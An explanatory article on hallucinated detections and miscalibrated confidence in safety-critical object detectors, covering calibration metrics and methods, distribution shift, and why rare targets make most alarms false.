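# Defences against hallucinated detections and miscalibrated confidence in safety-critical AI detectors

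## Detection models, their scores and the two failures

A detection model, or detector, is a program that takes an image, a medical scan or a sensor signal and reports whether a particular target is present. Hospitals use detectors to look for tumours, carmakers for pedestrians, schools for guns on camera, and armed forces for missiles. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. Training on many labelled examples sets the network's numerical values, so nobody writes rules for what a tumour looks like. Each report includes a score between 0 and 1, which people and machines commonly use as a measure of confidence.

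Two detector failures are more troublesome than ordinary mistakes because they make the confidence score less reliable as a warning of mistakes. A hallucinated detection occurs when the detector reports a target that is not there and gives it a high score. Miscalibration occurs when the scores do not match how often the detector is right, for example when only 70% of detections scored 0.9 are correct. Engineers have defences against both failures, but a defence against one may not reduce the other.

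### From image to detection

The simplest vision model is a classifier, which gives one answer per input. A classifier for chest X-rays might output "tumour, 0.8" for the whole film. Object detection is harder because nobody knows in advance how many objects an image contains. A detector outputs a list, possibly empty, in which each entry has a class label, a score and a box marking where the object is. It can therefore make many errors on a single street scene.

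*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes an influential detector design. A network first turns the image into a coarse grid of features. At each grid position it considers nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 candidate regions for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. For each candidate, the network outputs an objectness score, its estimate of how likely the region is to contain an object of interest rather than background, and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit.

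Most of these candidates are near-duplicates. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next-highest remaining box. This leaves about 2,000 regions, and up to 300 of them go on to a second stage. There the network gives each region a probability for every object class and for background, and adjusts the box again. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold and removes the remaining duplicates.

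Newer designs rearrange these steps. DETR, a transformer-based detector, always outputs 100 predictions per image and learns during training not to duplicate them, so it needs no suppression step. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that Faster R-CNN, the fast YOLO family and RT-DETR nonetheless share the same underlying logic, in which objectness filters out the background before the class and box are determined. It also gives the YOLO models' default threshold as only 0.25.

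Because of the threshold, the detector reports no score for an object it misses. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) shows an example with a giraffe behind a fence. DETR gave the giraffe a slightly higher probability of being background than of being a giraffe. The final output therefore contained no detection there and did not show that the model had been close to undecided.

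### Counting the errors

To grade a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. They usually measure the overlap by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. If they are offset by 5 pixels, it drops to 50/150, or 0.33. Many benchmarks require at least 0.5. Under that rule, if the detector's box is 5 pixels off a pedestrian's hand-drawn box, it counts as a false detection and the pedestrian counts as a miss, even though the box might have been accurate enough for a braking system.

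Now suppose a set of test images contains four pedestrians, and the detector produces five boxes.

| Score | What the box contains |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian |
| 0.90 | pedestrian |
| 0.70 | lamp post |
| 0.60 | pedestrian |
| 0.30 | shadow |

The detector draws no box around the fourth pedestrian. At a threshold of 0.5, it reports four pedestrians. Three reports are correct and one is a false alarm, the lamp post. The fourth pedestrian is a miss. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 3/4. Recall, the share of targets found, is also 3/4. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the lamp post and one of the correct reports, so precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 1/2.

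Real detectors face the same trade-off, and one that reports very little can easily avoid false alarms. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested two detectors on photographs edited to remove an object. One of them, YOLOE, almost never reported the removed object, but it also failed to find the object in the unedited photographs.

Average precision summarises the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. With detections ranked from highest to lowest score, the precision at the three correct ones is 1, 1 and 3/4. The pedestrian the detector missed counts as zero, so the average over the four pedestrians is 0.69. The mean over all classes is called mean average precision (mAP), and researchers usually rank object detectors by it.

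That figure can miss both failures. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave the average precision at 0.69. A detector can therefore top a ranking even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities. On hallucinations, Dhamija, Gunther and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that major benchmarks test for false detections but don't separate performance on known and unknown kinds of object.

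### Two uses of "hallucination"

The shadow that scored 0.30 is an ordinary false alarm. The evidence was weak and the score was low, so a modest threshold removes it. A threshold strict enough to remove a hallucinated detection also removes true detections, because the hallucination scores as high as a real target.

Object detection researchers use "hallucination" to mean confident output on out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data or objects of a class the detector never learned. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a detector that has a class for horses but not zebras, and labels a zebra "horse". To see how common such errors are, Wu and colleagues tested a YOLO model trained on driving scenes with two sets of 1,000 images, both selected to contain none of its classes, so every detection was false.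 The model produced 701 detections on images of objects resembling its classes and 666 on images of quite different things. These counts include every detection above the 0.25 confidence threshold, so some are weak false alarms that would not meet a strict definition of hallucination.

The other use comes from models that produce language. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied captions that named objects absent from the picture, such as a bench under a woman talking on her phone. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on their main test set contained at least one such object. This can happen with familiar objects. One caption put a fork beside a plate of broccoli because the preceding words made "fork" likely. A model that predicted the next word from those words ranked "fork" first, while a model working from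 the image alone did not have it among its top predictions.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can mention an object without asserting that it is in the image, as in "a bench for people to sit on". *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) therefore counts a mention as hallucinated only if the text asserts that the object is present and it is absent. By that measure, 28.2% of asserted mentions were hallucinated for the older model LLaVA-1.5, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for four newer models.

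The two uses of "hallucination" differ slightly. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) separates inventing an entity (reporting a dog where there is no animal) from giving a real one the wrong category (describing a cat as a dog). Under that scheme, the zebra labelled "horse" is a category error, whereas detector researchers would call it a hallucination. The broader use seems right for safety, because if police respond to a reported gun that is really an umbrella, the fact that the detector found a real object does little to reduce the danger.

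*LexiDet-OVD* (2026) tested OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts text prompts, by querying it only for classes absent from each image. OWL-ViT drew at least one false box in 649 of 17,947 queries, about 3.6%. For 176 of 2,799 pairs of image and class, whether it drew any box depended on the wording of the prompt.

### Why hallucination and miscalibration are separate

Calibration describes a whole population of detections. When a calibrated detector outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.8, about 80% of such detections should be pedestrians. The definition doesn't restrict where the other 20% fall. Huseljic and colleagues therefore treat calibration and the recognition of unfamiliar objects as separate properties, and a detector can have either, both or neither. They illustrate the second property with a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a car whose detector has classes only for cars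 and pedestrians.

| | Sheep get no box | Sheep come out as pedestrians at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | Detections scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time | Detections scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time overall |
| **Miscalibrated** | Detections scored 0.55 are right 95% of the time | Detections scored 0.95 are right 70% of the time |

The case in the top right cell can occur, although it looks contradictory. Suppose the detector issues 1,000 detections at a score of 0.95. Ordinary traffic accounts for 990 of them, of which 950 are correct. Sheep account for the other ten, all of which are wrong. With 950 of the 1,000 correct, the detector is perfectly calibrated at that score, yet it is wrong every time on sheep. A tester who looked only at the averages would miss this fault.

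The problem in the bottom left cell is underconfidence. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.6 discards detections that are nearly always right. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but a filter for unfamiliar objects would not help.

### Why scores run high far from the training data

Part of the explanation lies in how a network turns its raw outputs into probabilities. For raw outputs $f_1, \dots, f_K$, one per class, the standard softmax function assigns class $k$ the probability

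$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}.$$

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, based only on the differences between their raw outputs. Outputs of 5, 1 and 0 for horse, cow and dog give "horse" a probability of 0.98. Outputs of −5, −9 and −10 give it the same probability, even though the support for every class is weak. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) note in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes".

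Many detectors have a background class, which helps them reject things that the training images happened to contain outside the labelled boxes. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) calls these "known unknowns" and contrasts them with "unknown unknowns", classes absent from training altogether, which by definition no one can train a detector to reject. *The Overlooked Elephant* found, according to the summary in *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), that leading detectors often assigned unknown objects to known classes with high confidence, even when they had a background class or scored each class separately against all the rest. Detectors that score classes separately can give every class a low score, but they were never trained to do so for an unknown object such as a zebra.

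*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up an input can push a ReLU network's confidence towards 1. ReLU is the operation max(0, t), a common building block of vision networks. A network made from it divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the raw output for class $k$ is a linear function plus a constant, $f_k(x) = \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$. As an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The output for class $k$ is then $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, so the gap between the leading class and each rival grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax converts that gap into a probability that approaches 1.

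The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical coefficients $v_k$ in a region, and it covers almost every direction. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for miscalibration, divides all raw outputs by a constant. It does not help here because a gap between outputs that grows without limit still grows without limit after division.

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot move outward without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover images. Their experiments are more relevant to photographs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and showed it photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.80 on the house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. An even spread over the ten classes would have given a confidence of 0.10. A confidence cutoff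 that kept 95% of the test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Distance alone does not explain the zebra, though. Hein and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier to give low confidence on noise images, and its average confidence on fresh noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures to CIFAR-10 but different classes, its average confidence was still 0.76. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that adding a specially built class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. This guarantee offers little assurance about unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, which are the objects most likely to appear in front of a camera.

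### High-consequence uses

A use is high-consequence when misses and false alarms both do severe harm, the target is rare, and there is little time to check. Sorting holiday photographs on a phone is not such a use, because filing a zebra under "horses" does little harm. An operator could stop false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more real targets, and a missed gun or tumour can kill. False alarms can also do grave harm. Police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after a gun detector flagged his bag of crisps. When targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real targets.

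The available remedies depend on how much time there is to act. Hein and colleagues suggest that when an input is far from the training data, a self-driving car should turn to its other sensors and a diagnostic system should refer the case to a human doctor. A radiologist usually has time for a second look at a scan, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so any check on an uncertain pedestrian detection has to finish within a fraction of a second.

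## How calibration makes scores match accuracy

Calibration, the agreement between a detector's scores and how often it is right, has an exact definition. With $S$ for the score and $Y = 1$ for a correct detection, it requires

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Checking this takes labelled test data, and few detections share exactly the same score. Testers therefore sort detections into bins, for example all those scored between 0.9 and 1.0, and compare each bin's average score with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

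$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total.

Suppose a detector produces 100 detections with an average score of 0.95, of which 80 are correct, and another 100 with an average score of 0.55, of which 50 are correct. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the detections, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.10. Researchers usually multiply the ECE by 100 and would report 10 points.

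A detector can have zero calibration error and still not be useful. If 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a tumour, a classifier that outputs 0.02 for every film is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a radiologist decide which film to look at first. The classifier lacks discrimination, the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) treats discrimination as a separate property from calibration, with its own measures. A calibration error therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

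### Rescaling a finished detector's scores

The easiest way to reduce the error is to correct the detector's scores without changing the detector itself. Engineers call this post-hoc calibration. They run the detector on labelled images it did not train on, then fit a function, called the calibrator, that turns each raw score into a corrected one.

Temperature scaling, the simplest calibrator, divides raw outputs by a constant $T$. For a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the raw output is the logit, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. In the example above, detections scored 0.95 should have scored 0.80. The logits of these scores are 2.94 and 1.39, so $T$ must be about 2.1. Dividing by the same $T$ lowers the logit of 0.55 from 0.20 to 0.09, which corresponds to a score of about 0.52. The gaps between score and accuracy are now roughly 0 and 0.02, and the ECE has fallen from 0.10 to 0.01. In practice, a program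 searches for the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows steeply when a confident score is wrong.

A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, and zero divided by anything is still zero. Temperature scaling therefore cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, and it can't repair a detector whose detections at 0.4 are right 60% of the time. Platt scaling adds a shift $b$ to the stretch $a$:

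$$s_{\text{new}} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit back into a score.

The shift in Platt scaling can matter a great deal. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested whether a vehicle could use the scores of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, to estimate how likely a region is to be free of objects. For regions of one fixed size, the ECE was 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.54, and Platt scaling to 0.002. This is roughly what we would expect if the raw scores were nearly certain and wrong, because even a huge $T$ can only pull them back to 0.5. On regions of other sizes, though, the recalibrated detectors did about as badly as the uncalibrated ones.

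Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits a step function that never falls as the raw score increases. If three equally large groups of detections, in order of rising score, are 40%, 60% and 50% correct, the method merges the last two and gives both a corrected score of 0.55. The step function can fit almost any pattern of miscalibration, but with only a few labelled detections it also fits random variation in the sample. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis* warns of greater variance when the calibration set is small.

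None of these methods reverses the order of two scores if the same calibrator adjusts both. In the earlier street scene, the lamp post at 0.70 would still rank above the pedestrian at 0.60. Post-hoc calibration changes what a score means, but it does not help the detector tell a lamp post from a person.

The choice of labelled images matters as much as the choice of formula. A detector usually performs better on its training images than on new ones, so *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) warns against concluding from training data that a detector is well calibrated. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes a newer variant that sets a separate temperature for each input. Fitting it requires both the usual held-out set and a set of images unrelated to the task.

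### Calibrating during training

The alternative is to train the network to produce better-calibrated scores. Ordinary training sets the target for each class to exactly 0 or 1, which rewards ever more extreme scores. *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) names this as an important cause of overconfidence. Train-time calibration adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to penalise scores that don't match accuracy. It needs no held-out images but requires retraining the detector.

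Cal-DETR modifies detectors of the DETR family, in which a stack of layers successively refines each prediction. For every object and class, it computes the variance $u$ of the raw output across layers and multiplies the final raw output by $1 - \tanh(u)$, so outputs that vary more between layers shrink more towards zero. With a variance of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.54, and a score of 0.88 becomes 0.75. A second component, logit mixing, blends each object's raw outputs with the average over all the objects, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and softens the training labels to match.

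Munir and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. It reduced the calibration error of Deformable DETR, a successor to DETR, from 12.8 to 8.4 points. Temperature scaling, the post-hoc method they compared it with, raised the error to 14.2. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, 2023) had also reported that its train-time loss beat strong calibration baselines, so on this evidence retraining seemed worth the effort.

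### Measures made for detectors

Expected calibration error (ECE) suits classifiers, but a detector's box can be wrong in its class, its position or both. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adapted ECE to detectors by sorting boxes into bins and using precision in place of accuracy. This measure, called detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), usually counts a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

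D-ECE doesn't measure how well a correct box fits its object. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) therefore proposed a localisation-aware error (LaECE), which compares the average score with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. LaECE is computed separately for each class so that common classes don't outweigh rare ones. Suppose a bin has an average score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.8, and its correct boxes overlap their objects by 0.75 on average. The D-ECE for this bin is zero, but LaECE compares the score with 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which gives a gap of 20 points. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) later proposed LaECE₀, in which the score should equal the expected overlap, and a box that touches no object counts as an overlap of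 zero.

These measures give the score different meanings, and one calibrator cannot do well on all of them. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to minimise D-ECE on COCO, D-ECE fell from 12.8 to 0.9 points while LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3. Someone therefore has to decide what the score should mean before a calibrator is fitted. For a gun alarm, the probability that a gun is present seems the right meaning. A braking system also needs the pedestrian's location, so the fit of the box matters more.

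Averaging D-ECE over several overlap requirements, as researchers do with average precision, makes the measure unreliable. Kuzucu and colleagues give the example of a single box with an overlap of 0.60 and a score of $p$. At a requirement of 0.50 the box is correct, so its error is $1 - p$. At 0.75 it is wrong, so its error is $p$. The average is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - p + p) = 0.5$ for every possible score, so no score is better than any other.

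Calibration can also depend on object size. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, which had the same average precision on medium-sized objects. FCOS was better calibrated on those objects, but the two had similar calibration errors on small ones. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration* presents calibrators that use a box's position and dimensions as well as its score. They need more data than calibrators that use only the score, because the labelled detections have to cover every combination of score, position and size.

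For very small targets, the definition of a correct box also becomes unreliable. In the earlier example, a box 10 pixels wide that was 2 pixels off had an overlap of 0.67. A box 4 pixels wide with the same offset has an overlap of 0.33 and counts as a false detection. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) studies people in infrared drone images, where targets are often this small, and replaces overlap with a measure that does not depend on scale. A calibrator fitted with the usual overlap rule would learn to assign low confidence to detections that had found a person.

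Even human labels are an imperfect reference. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared current detectors' probabilities with soft labels, which express annotators' uncertainty as a probability instead of a yes or no. The two differed significantly on all four datasets tested.

### Duplicates, thresholds and misses

The processing steps after the network can also change a detector's calibration. Huseljic and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN was underconfident about objects before post-processing and overconfident afterwards. One plausible reason is that post-processing deletes all but one of the good boxes around a pedestrian, which had all counted as correct, but keeps isolated false boxes. A smaller share of the remaining boxes would then be correct. Engineers should therefore fit a calibrator to the final detections, after duplicates have been removed.

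The threshold has a similar effect. Oksuz and colleagues demonstrated it by adding "dummy" detections, each a single pixel with a score of zero, to bring the total to as many as 500 per image. The dummies are perfectly calibrated because they are always wrong and score zero. Adding more of them lowered LaECE, although the detector had not improved and average precision did not change. Real detectors also output many surplus boxes. ATSS, for example, output an average of 86.4 boxes per COCO image, compared with 7.3 actual objects.

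Discarding low-scoring detections removes this padding, but the result then depends on the cutoff. Many papers computed D-ECE on detections scored above 0.30 and average precision on the top 100 detections per image, so the two figures described different sets of boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues recomputed the comparison between Cal-DETR and temperature scaling over a range of thresholds. Cal-DETR did better only at 0.30, and temperature scaling was clearly better at every other threshold.

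Missed objects have no scores, so D-ECE does not count them, as Munir and colleagues note. A detector can therefore lower its calibration error by not reporting difficult objects. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) proposes averaging the error over real objects instead of detections, with the maximum penalty for any unmatched object. In the earlier street scene, the three pedestrians found at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 would contribute squared errors of 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.16. The missed pedestrian would contribute 1, nearly six times the other three combined.

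Oksuz, Kuzucu and their colleagues address the problem by reporting calibration alongside the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which combines misses, false alarms and poor box fit in one number, where 0 is perfect and 100 is worst. They also choose each detector's threshold to minimise LRP. For example, Co-DETR is one of the most accurate detectors they calibrated, and with isotonic regression it has the lowest LaECE₀ of all the detectors tested. Its reports are correct 89.9% of the time, but it finds only 77.3% of the objects.

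### Post-hoc calibration against retraining

Oksuz and colleagues introduced the first of these large comparisons, the Self-Aware Object Detection tests, in 2023. They trained some detectors on COCO and tested them on 45,000 photographs from Objects365, another general collection. They trained others on the driving dataset nuImages and tested them on 45,000 images from BDD100k. A further 110,000 images contained none of the known classes, and a self-aware detector was supposed to reject them outright. The researchers also added fog, blur, noise and similar effects to each set of 45,000 images, at three levels of severity.

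A straight-line calibrator for each class reduced Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 43.3 to 17.7 points on the general photographs and from 26.5 to 9.8 on the driving images. It slightly raised ATSS's LaECE on the general photographs, from 15.7 to 16.8. LRP did not change in any of these cases. No detector scored above 44.7 out of 100 on the overall measure, which combines accuracy, calibration, robustness to damaged images and the rejection of unfamiliar ones. Oksuz and colleagues advise extra care before deploying such models where safety is critical.

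A year later, Kuzucu and colleagues examined why post-hoc calibration had performed so much worse than train-time losses. The earlier papers had trained detectors on COCO but fitted temperature scaling on Objects365. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression separately on each dataset and measured D-ECE on held-out COCO images.

| Deformable DETR on COCO | D-ECE (points) |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.8 |
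| Cal-DETR, retrained | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 | 14.2 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on COCO | 1.3 |

The earlier comparison had therefore mostly measured the harm from fitting on the wrong images. The comparison on Cityscapes, a set of urban driving scenes about 40 times smaller than COCO, had a second flaw, because the standard Deformable DETR had been trained with settings meant for COCO. Its error was 13.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Cal-DETR. With larger images and four times as many passes through the data, the standard detector's error fell to 2.9 points and Cal-DETR's to 4.0. Much of the special loss's apparent benefit had come from comparing it with a poorly trained detector.

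Kuzucu and colleagues then applied isotonic regression to 14 detectors of very different designs. The detectors' LaECE₀ fell from between 10.6 and 34.4 points to between 6.7 and 8.9, with almost no change in LRP. This is strong evidence for trying post-hoc calibration first. Munir and colleagues object that many real applications have no held-out set. The objection is fair for a detector bought from a supplier, but a team that has labelled enough images to train its own detector can usually set some aside for calibration.

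Later papers largely accept this result. *Correctness Metric Matters* concludes that train-time calibration is worthwhile only when it targets a problem that rescaling cannot fix, such as a faulty definition of correctness. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) uses labels from several annotators to improve calibration. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) leaves the scores unchanged and focuses on choosing the threshold, because better-calibrated scores alone do not guarantee any particular miss rate.

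### Groups hidden by a good average

Suppose a car's detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.8, half in daylight and half at night, and that 95% of the daylight detections and 65% of the night ones are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, so the detector is perfectly calibrated at 0.8. A calibrator that uses only the score will therefore leave it at 0.8, even though 35% of the night detections are wrong.

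Testers can find this fault if they think to separate day from night. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, address the harder case in which nobody knows which groups to compare. For a model with score $f(x)$ on input $x$, they define the miscalibration field

$$\delta(x) = E[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,],$$

which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. A single outcome gives a very noisy estimate of this quantity. Their method therefore trains a network to place inputs close together when their errors tend to go in the same direction, and then averages the errors over each neighbourhood. A penalty stops the network from giving every input a neighbourhood of its own, which would merely reproduce the noise.

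The first test used artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated, whose errors nearly cancelled overall. Without information about the clusters, the method produced estimates that correlated at 0.95 with the true field. The second test covered 48 combinations of 12 language models and four benchmarks. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 6 points, and that region contained 41% of the test examples on average. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling reduced the overall error but often worsened calibration on inputs where it had been good. A correction based on the estimated field reduced the error in the bad regions without this side effect.

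These figures come from language models answering questions with right or wrong answers, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in image detectors. We have reason to expect it there too, because calibration varies with box size. Results from Kuzucu and colleagues also suggest that averaging can hide large errors. After isotonic regression, Deformable DETR had a LaECE₀ of 7.7 points on COCO. When they compared each detection's score with its own overlap instead of averaging within bins, the typical gap was 23.1 points, only a little better than the 27.1 before calibration. On LVIS, a dataset with about 1,000 classes, many of them rare, a standard detector still had an error of 17.1 points after calibration. Guns and missiles are likely to be rare classes too, with few labelled examples to calibrate on.

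### Fog, damaged images and new datasets

Post-hoc calibration assumes that the images in use resemble those in the calibration set. To test what happens when they don't, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on ordinary images and applied it unchanged to harder ones. All figures are for Deformable DETR, and lower is better in every column.

| Test images | LaECE₀, uncalibrated | LaECE₀, Cal-DETR | LaECE₀, isotonic | LRP, isotonic |
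|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 7.7 | 57.2 |
| COCO with blur, noise and other damage | 14.6 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 71.5 |
| Objects365 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 72.0 |
| Cityscapes, clear | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 56.8 |
| Cityscapes in fog | 18.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Cityscapes with other damage | 21.4 | 23.0 | 16.4 | 80.5 |

The clear-weather calibrator worked well in fog, where its error was only one point higher. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the fog is simulated on photographs of the same streets from the same cameras. Real fog may also change the traffic, the light and the state of the lens. The calibrator lost most of its advantage under the other kinds of damage, and it was slightly worse than no calibration on a new dataset.

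The earlier result for Faster R-CNN seems to contradict this, since a calibrator fitted on COCO more than halved that detector's error on Objects365. This is probably because Faster R-CNN was so overconfident that even a rough correction helped, whereas Deformable DETR had less to gain and the finer details of its correction did not carry over. Munir and colleagues report a more puzzling result for a detector trained on Cityscapes. Fitting temperature scaling on BDD100k reduced its D-ECE in fog from 19.5 to 14.6 points, but more than doubled it on daylight images from BDD100k itself, from 11.7 to 24.5. Choosing images from the right dataset is evidently not enough. Part of the explanation may be that low-scoring detections dominated the fitting, which Kuzucu and colleagues warn can happen unless engineers remove them first.

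For detectors that accept text prompts, rewording the prompt can have an effect like changing the dataset. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. The best threshold also varied between models, from 0.10 for OWLv2 to 0.41 for SAM3. A calibrator fitted with one prompt may not be valid for another.

The natural remedy is to recalibrate under the new conditions, but this requires labelled images from them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move between domains, describes recalibration without such labels as difficult and notes that miscalibration can vary by class, scale and region of the image. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tries to avoid needing new labels by adjusting the correction according to how familiar each object looks. If only the base rate has changed and engineers know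 the new rate, they can calculate the correction.

Recalibration would not restore the detections lost in fog. In the table, LRP on Cityscapes rises from 56.8 to 69.5 in fog, even though the scores remain nearly as well calibrated as before. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) also concludes from this study and the Self-Aware tests that shifted conditions hurt a detector mainly by causing misses, and that recalibration can repair its confidence while its accuracy still falls. Both studies tuned their thresholds on images like the training data and kept them for the harder images, so neither can guarantee a miss rate in fog. Calibrated scores alone would not warn a driver about pedestrians the detector had missed.

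## Why most alarms can be false when the target is rare

A detector can classify nearly every input correctly and still be wrong in most of its alerts. This happens when targets are so rare that false alarms on even a tiny share of the target-free inputs outnumber them. The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision. Testers usually measure it on benchmarks with many targets, so the result does not carry over to a school corridor where months may pass without a gun.

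### From error rates to correct alerts

Three quantities determine the PPV. The base rate $\pi$ is the share of inputs that contain the target. The sensitivity $q$ is the share of those inputs on which the detector raises an alert. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of target-free inputs on which it also raises one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives

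$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{target})\,P(\text{target})}{P(\text{alert})}.$$

An alert can come from a target, with probability $\pi q$, or from a target-free input, with probability $(1-\pi)f$. The denominator is the sum of the two, so

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose one camera frame in a million shows a gun, and a detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Among 100 million frames, 100 show a gun and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the frames without a gun, so only about 1% of its roughly 10,100 alerts are correct. In a test where half the images contained guns, about 99.99% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

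| Base rate | PPV at 99% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the detector found every gun, it would gain one correct alert in 100 million frames, and its PPV would still be about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise the PPV to 9%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate, 1 in a million. A second check, by a person or another sensor, would also make about half the alerts correct if it removed 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept the true ones.

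Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He considered programs that search log records for signs of a break-in and assumed that about 20 records in a million came from an attack. Even a program that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be correct. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such programs more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

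### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A calibrated score has the same problem, because calibration holds only for the mix of cases on which engineers measured it. The correction for a known change in base rate is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. For a score $s$ calibrated at base rate $\pi_0$, the corrected probability $p$ at base rate $\pi_1$ satisfies

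$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

A detector calibrated on images of which half contained a gun might give an image a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The base rate's odds in calibration were 1 to 1. If one image in a thousand contains a gun where the detector is used, the new base rate's odds are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are then 9/999, or about 0.009, so the probability that the image contains a gun is about 0.9%. The score would have to be 0.999 for an even chance of a gun, and about 0.9999 for a 90% chance.

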